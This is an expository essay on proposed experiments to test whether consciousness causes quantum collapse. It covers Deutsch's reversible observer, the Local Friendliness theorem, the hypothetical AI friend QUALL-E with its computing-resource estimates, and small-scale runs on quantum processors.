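The size of the measuring device is another obstacle. *Macroscopic superpositions require tremendous measurement devices* (Skotiniotis, Dür and Sekatski, 2017) calculates that the device must be quadratically larger than the superposition it certifies, so a superposition the size of a cat would need a device the size of the Earth. The limit arises because the device has to supply a reference for phase or direction, and it doesn't apply to superpositions of different relations between the parts of a system. Two experiences might differ in this way, so the obstacle may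 be avoidable.

A further result concerns the number of operations that the test takes. Let |x⟩ and |y⟩ be the complete physical states of someone who has seen green and someone who has seen blue. To detect interference, we must distinguish (|x⟩ + |y⟩)/√2 from (|x⟩ − |y⟩)/√2, or "plus" from "minus". Aaronson, Atia and Susskind (2020), in *On the Hardness of Detecting Macroscopic Superpositions*, proved that this is about as hard as swapping |x⟩ and |y⟩:

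- **From swapping to detecting.** A swap leaves "plus" unchanged and reverses the sign of "minus". If a spare qubit controls whether the swap happens, that qubit registers the sign.
- **From detecting to swapping.** Run the circuit that distinguishes "plus" from "minus", reverse the sign if the answer is "minus", and run the circuit backwards. This turns |x⟩ into |y⟩ and |y⟩ into |x⟩.

There is one exception. Being able to turn |x⟩ into |y⟩ and |y⟩ into −|x⟩ may be no help in detecting interference.

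Anyone who could detect interference between a live cat and a dead one could also revive the dead one, which Aaronson and colleagues call "quantum necromancy". Likewise, anyone who could show that Wigner's friend was in a superposition could also swap the friend's memory of a flash for a memory of no flash, correct in every microscopic detail.

This is far easier to do with a program on a quantum computer. To swap "has read 0" with "has read 1", we run the program backwards to the point before it read the bit, flip the bit and run the program forwards again. This takes about twice as many operations as the original observation.

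### Deutsch's proposal

Deutsch expected that machines would sooner or later think as well as people do, and that one of them could be persuaded to take part. He suggested storing its memory in microscopic components shielded from heat, or in superconducting currents, which many quantum computers now use. In his experiment, this observer, "Professor X", reads a qubit:

1. The qubit starts in the state (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2 and X is ready to read it.
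2. X reads the qubit. If nothing collapses, the state becomes (|0⟩|X₀⟩ + |1⟩|X₁⟩)/√2, where X₀ has seen 0 and X₁ has seen 1.
3. X writes a note to certify that he has one, and only one, of the two values in mind. He does not reveal which. The note is the same in both terms.
4. The experimenters run the observation backwards but leave the note alone. X forgets the value, and the qubit returns to (|0⟩ + |1⟩)/√2.
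5. They test whether the qubit is in the "plus" state.

As in the earlier experiments, the answer is always "plus" if there is no collapse, but if X's observation causes collapse at a rate Γ, the chance of "plus" after a time t is ½(1 + e^(−Γt)).

Deutsch expected the result to be "plus" every time. X would then have proof that he had known a single value, although the interference required both values. Deutsch thought X would have to conclude that two copies of him had existed and then merged, as in the many-worlds interpretation.

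The note cannot support this conclusion. Wiseman, Cavalcanti and Rieffel (2022) point out in *A “thoughtful” Local Friendliness no-go theorem* that the note must be identical, down to the last atom, whichever value X has in mind, because any difference would weaken the interference. X could just as well press a button that always prints the same message. Wigner's friend presents the same problem, since he says that he saw a definite result even if he is in a superposition.

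Deutsch's experiment can therefore show whether X collapsed the state, but not whether X was conscious. Getting "plus" every time refutes the consciousness-collapse thesis only if we have other reasons to think X had an experience.

### A simulated brain

Chalmers and McQueen propose using a detailed simulation of a human brain as the observer. This has an advantage over using an artificial mind of unknown design, because the original brain certainly belongs to a conscious person. If the simulation showed interference, they would conclude that the computational structure of a human brain does not cause collapse. If interference disappeared, they would have evidence that this structure does cause collapse.

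Even if the test showed interference, real brains might still cause collapse through something the simulation omits, such as their biology. Someone who thinks consciousness requires living cells would have predicted interference.

To rule out ordinary errors as the cause of lost interference, experimenters could run two programs of the same length on the same machine. One would simulate a working brain, and the other would perform the same number of operations on meaningless data. If only the brain simulation lost interference, the cause would probably lie in what it computed.

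Error correction would sharpen the comparison because it repairs small, local disturbances but could not undo a collapse between two states of the program. Such a collapse would act like a measurement of the encoded data itself.

### The Local Friendliness theorem

Someone could accept interference in Deutsch's experiment and still hold that X saw one definite result, perhaps because quantum mechanics misdescribes X. In 2020, Kok-Wei Bong and colleagues published a theorem that challenges this position without assuming that quantum mechanics is correct. It combines the Wigner's friend thought experiment with the experiments John Bell devised for entangled particles.

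In the simplest version, a friend called Charlie shares a pair of entangled qubits with Bob, who is far away. Charlie measures his qubit inside a sealed laboratory and gets a result c of +1 or −1. Alice, who is outside, then chooses either to ask Charlie for his result and adopt it as her own, or to undo his measurement and measure the qubit differently. Bob also chooses between two measurements.

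Two assumptions together make up Local Friendliness:

- **Absoluteness of observed events.** If someone observes a result, it is a single fact for everyone, not just a fact relative to that person.
- **Local agency.** A suitably random choice is not correlated with relevant events outside its future light cone, the region that a light signal from it could reach.

Write A₁ for Alice's result when she asks Charlie, A₂ for her result when she undoes his measurement, and B₁ and B₂ for Bob's results. All are +1 or −1, and angle brackets mean an average over many runs. Local Friendliness implies that

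S = ⟨A₁B₁⟩ + ⟨A₁B₂⟩ + ⟨A₂B₁⟩ − ⟨A₂B₂⟩ ≤ 2

To see why, sort the runs by Charlie's result, which exists in every run if observed events are absolute. Local agency implies that neither Alice's choice nor Bob's affects this sorting. Within one group, let β₁ and β₂ be Bob's average results and α the average of A₂. Local agency also implies that neither person's averages depend on the other's choice.

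A₁ equals c, so in the group where c is +1, the first two terms of S add up to β₁ + β₂. If results a and b are each +1 or −1, then ab = 1 − |a − b| and −ab = 1 − |a + b|. The last two terms therefore add up to at most 2 − |α − β₁| − |α + β₂|, which is at most 2 − |β₁ + β₂|. The total is then at most 2, and the same reasoning works when c is −1.

Quantum mechanics allows S to reach 2√2, or about 2.83, if Alice can undo Charlie's measurement. Undoing it restores the entanglement between the two qubits, so she and Bob get the same results as if Charlie had never looked.

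If Charlie's consciousness collapses the state, undoing his measurement doesn't bring the entanglement back. With the settings that would otherwise give 2.83, and collapse at a rate Γ over a time t,

S = √2(1 + e^(−Γt))

Complete collapse gives S = 1.41, well below the limit of 2. S exceeds 2 only if more than about 41% of the interference survives. A defender of the thesis can therefore keep both parts of Local Friendliness and predict that S will stay at or below 2 whenever the friend is conscious and collapse is fast.

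In this version, the inequality has the same form as one of Bell's, but Bell needed stronger assumptions, such as that measurement results are fixed in advance. According to *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026), the two sets of limits differ once Alice and Bob each have three settings, and some results then break Bell's limits but not those of Local Friendliness. Some ways around Bell's theorem don't work against the Local Friendliness theorem. *Implications of Local Friendliness violation for quantum causality* (2021) gives the example of dropping the assumption that common causes explain every correlation, which doesn't help because the new theorem doesn't use that assumption.

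### A thinking machine as the friend

Bong and colleagues did not specify what counts as an observer, so anyone who disliked an experiment's result could deny that its "friend" had observed anything. Wiseman and colleagues try to answer this objection by proposing a friend that thinks as well as humans do. They call it QUALL-E, and it takes the role of Charlie in the experiment.

QUALL-E first talks with people until they accept its intelligence as equal to their own. The experimenters then cut it off from the outside world for about two seconds. It reads its qubit, thinks about the value and sends Alice a message that reveals it. Alice either reads the message or returns it unread and has the computer run backwards. After the reversal, QUALL-E passes her the qubit to measure.

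Wiseman and colleagues prove that six assumptions cannot all be true, and give an approach to quantum mechanics that rejects each one:

| Assumption | Meaning | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Local Agency | as above | hidden-variable theories such as Bohm's |
| Physical Supervenience | every thought depends on physical events in a particular brain or processor | a "single-mind" version of many worlds, in which minds are not part of the physical state |
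| Ego Absolutism | the thoughts I can communicate are real without qualification | Everett's many worlds, where they are real only relative to a branch |
| Friendliness | if a system shows cognitive ability at least equal to mine, the thoughts it communicates are as real as mine | spontaneous-collapse theories |
| Human-Level Artificial Intelligence | a digital computer can run it | Penrose |
| Universal Quantum Computing | it is possible at very large scale and high speed | Chalmers and McQueen's model |

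Which assumption a defender of the thesis rejects depends on her theory of consciousness. Chalmers and McQueen's model appears in the last row because, if QUALL-E is conscious, it would collapse its own superposition. But a defender who restricts consciousness to living things has no reason to expect quantum computers to fail, so she should predict that S will exceed 2. She must then give up Friendliness, because QUALL-E's thoughts would lack the definite reality of ours.

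The theorem refers to thoughts because Wiseman and colleagues wanted to avoid disputes about consciousness. Kent (2023), in *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness*, doubts that this works. He argues that the reasons for the assumptions hold up only if we replace "thoughtfulness" with "consciousness" or "conscious thoughtfulness". This objection is appealing. Most of us are certain that our thoughts are real because we experience them, and a machine could show great cognitive ability without experiencing anything.

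Kent also finds a gap in the proof. The number of thoughtful agents might change during the experiment, perhaps from one QUALL-E to two and back, so there need not be a single result c. He argues that this could happen even in versions of quantum theory with only one world, so the theorem needs an extra assumption to exclude it.

The experiment would also raise ethical problems. QUALL-E might object to losing a second of its life, or fear that the reversal would destroy it and create a replacement. Wiseman and colleagues would require its consent and perhaps let it withdraw from any run. They would have to trust it to read the qubit and report honestly, and they suggest repeating the experiment with several different AIs.

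### How large a computer would it take?

Wiseman and colleagues estimate what QUALL-E would need if human-level thought takes 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations per second:

1. Each arithmetic operation takes about 10,000 elementary logic gates, so one second of thought takes 10¹⁹ gates.
2. To make the program reversible, they give every gate a spare bit that preserves the information it would otherwise discard. This brings the total to about 10¹⁹ bits.
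3. Working space for moving data around triples this to 3 × 10¹⁹ logical qubits, each of which consists of many physical qubits with error correction.
4. Many gates can run at once, so a second of thought takes 10¹¹ successive steps. Moving data between distant qubits and building the required gates raise this to 10¹⁴.
5. At about 189 microseconds per step, the whole calculation takes almost 600 years.

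If each logical qubit needs 1,000 physical ones, the machine would need 3 × 10²² physical qubits. Google's Willow chip has 105. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem*, a review from October 2026, describes the experiment as science fiction for the foreseeable future.

The estimate is a rough upper limit. Wiseman and colleagues think that faster gates and better error correction could reduce it by a factor of 10,000 to a million, and that a design suited to the particular AI could reduce it by about another factor of 10,000. With the largest reductions, QUALL-E would think at human speed. They also note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needs only about 10¹² operations per second to write as fast as a person. With that figure, their formula gives about five months instead of 600 years.

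QUALL-E must think quickly for the Local Friendliness test because no light signal may pass between it and Bob while it is thinking. If each thought takes about a second, Bob has to be roughly 300,000 kilometres away, most of the distance to the Moon. If each takes 600 years, he has to be hundreds of light years away.

Deutsch's experiment does not need Bob, so it could use a much slower mind. A slow mind would make the test more sensitive, since its superposition would have to survive longer. If a thought took five months, a collapse rate of one per month would destroy nearly all the interference. The test gains this sensitivity only if the slow program is conscious and the collapse rate depends on ordinary time rather than on the program's own pace.

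### Small-scale runs

In 2020, Bong and colleagues ran a version of their experiment with a single photon as the friend. The photon's path recorded its polarisation, and the results exceeded the limits set by Local Friendliness. They described the experiment as a proof of principle, since few people would call a photon's path an observer.

Zeng, Labib and Russo used larger friends in *Towards violations of Local Friendliness with quantum computers* (2024). Their Charlie is a row of qubits that all copy the value of the measured qubit, so his two possible states are |00…0⟩ and |11…1⟩. Bob's side needs no real friend, which keeps the circuit small. The researchers ran the circuits on quantum processors and reported results above the Local Friendliness limit.

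The "branch factor" compares friends of different sizes. It is the number of operations needed to detect interference between the friend's two states, minus the number needed to tell the states apart. Aaronson and colleagues showed that the first number is roughly the difficulty of swapping the states. For n copied qubits, swapping the states takes n operations and telling them apart takes 1, so the branch factor is n − 1. A single photon has a branch factor of 0. The largest friend on a processor had a branch factor of 16, which corresponds to 17 qubits.

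These runs have loopholes. For instance, qubits on one chip are much too close together to rule out a signal between Alice's side and Bob's. Noise also limits the size of the friend. If errors simply randomise the state, S can exceed 2 only when at least 71% of runs are free of errors.

Zeng and colleagues propose to repeat the experiment with increasingly large branch factors. If the violations stopped above some threshold, and noise could not explain why, that would be evidence for collapse and for a particular definition of an observer. But a high branch factor has little to do with having a mind. Two states produced by random circuits can have an enormous branch factor, and nobody thinks they describe different experiences. Seventeen copies of one bit do not have a mind either. So far, the runs count against theories in which any physical record causes collapse, but not against theories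 in which collapse requires a mind.

### Can a mind be conscious if we can undo it?

Scott Aaronson has suggested that consciousness may require irreversibility. On this view, a conscious system must leave lasting traces in its surroundings as it thinks, so a mind whose thinking someone can completely undo may have no experience. Zeng and colleagues list irreversibility among the features that might make something an observer.

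Ordinary brains and computers meet this condition, since both constantly release heat. QUALL-E would meet it only some of the time. Wiseman and colleagues plan to let the computer discard its spare bits at regular intervals, which makes its normal operation irreversible, but during the experiment it has to keep those bits until Alice has decided what to do. If Aaronson is right, QUALL-E could be conscious while people are getting to know it and lose consciousness when the test begins, although it runs the same program throughout.

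If a mind must leave irreversible traces in its surroundings to be conscious, interference experiments could not test the thesis that consciousness causes collapse. A mind whose computation we could reverse would not be conscious, so the thesis would predict ordinary interference. A conscious mind would already have left traces, and decoherence would hide the interference whether or not consciousness caused collapse.

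The suggestion also needs to be more exact. If a mind lacks experience only when someone undoes its thoughts, whether QUALL-E felt anything depends on what Alice decides afterwards. If it lacks experience whenever someone *could* undo them, its consciousness depends on her equipment. A better version would refer only to what has physically happened, such as whether a trace has escaped beyond recovery. Even then, we would need a reason to think that escaping heat contributes to experience, since discarding a spare bit changes nothing in what QUALL-E perceives, remembers or reports.

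### Would the result apply to ordinary chips?

Suppose a program on a quantum computer shows full interference. A computational functionalist who thinks the program is conscious should conclude that its consciousness does not cause rapid collapse on any machine, including an ordinary one. But she first needs to check that the reversible version run on the quantum computer is the same program as the ordinary version. It produces the same answers, but it keeps intermediate results that an ordinary chip would erase. This difference could matter if consciousness depends on internal organisation as well as answers, as Kanai and Ma think.

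On other theories of consciousness, the test shows very little about ordinary computers. Under integrated information theory, we can't infer anything about the latches in a laptop from interference on a quantum processor, because the hardware is different. If consciousness requires irreversibility, the ordinary version of the program might be conscious and cause collapse even though the reversible version isn't conscious and doesn't cause collapse. If consciousness requires living tissue, neither machine causes collapse.

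A loss of interference would be more informative. Suppose a brain simulation lost interference and a meaningless program of the same length on the same machine did not. Experimenters could repeat the comparison on computers made from superconducting circuits, trapped ions and neutral atoms. If the same difference appeared across different kinds of hardware, the best explanation would be a collapse law that depends on computation. We would then have good reason to expect the same program to cause collapse on an ordinary chip, where heat makes a direct test impossible. If the difference appeared on only one kind of machine, the hardware would be the more likely cause, and the result would not apply to ordinary chips.
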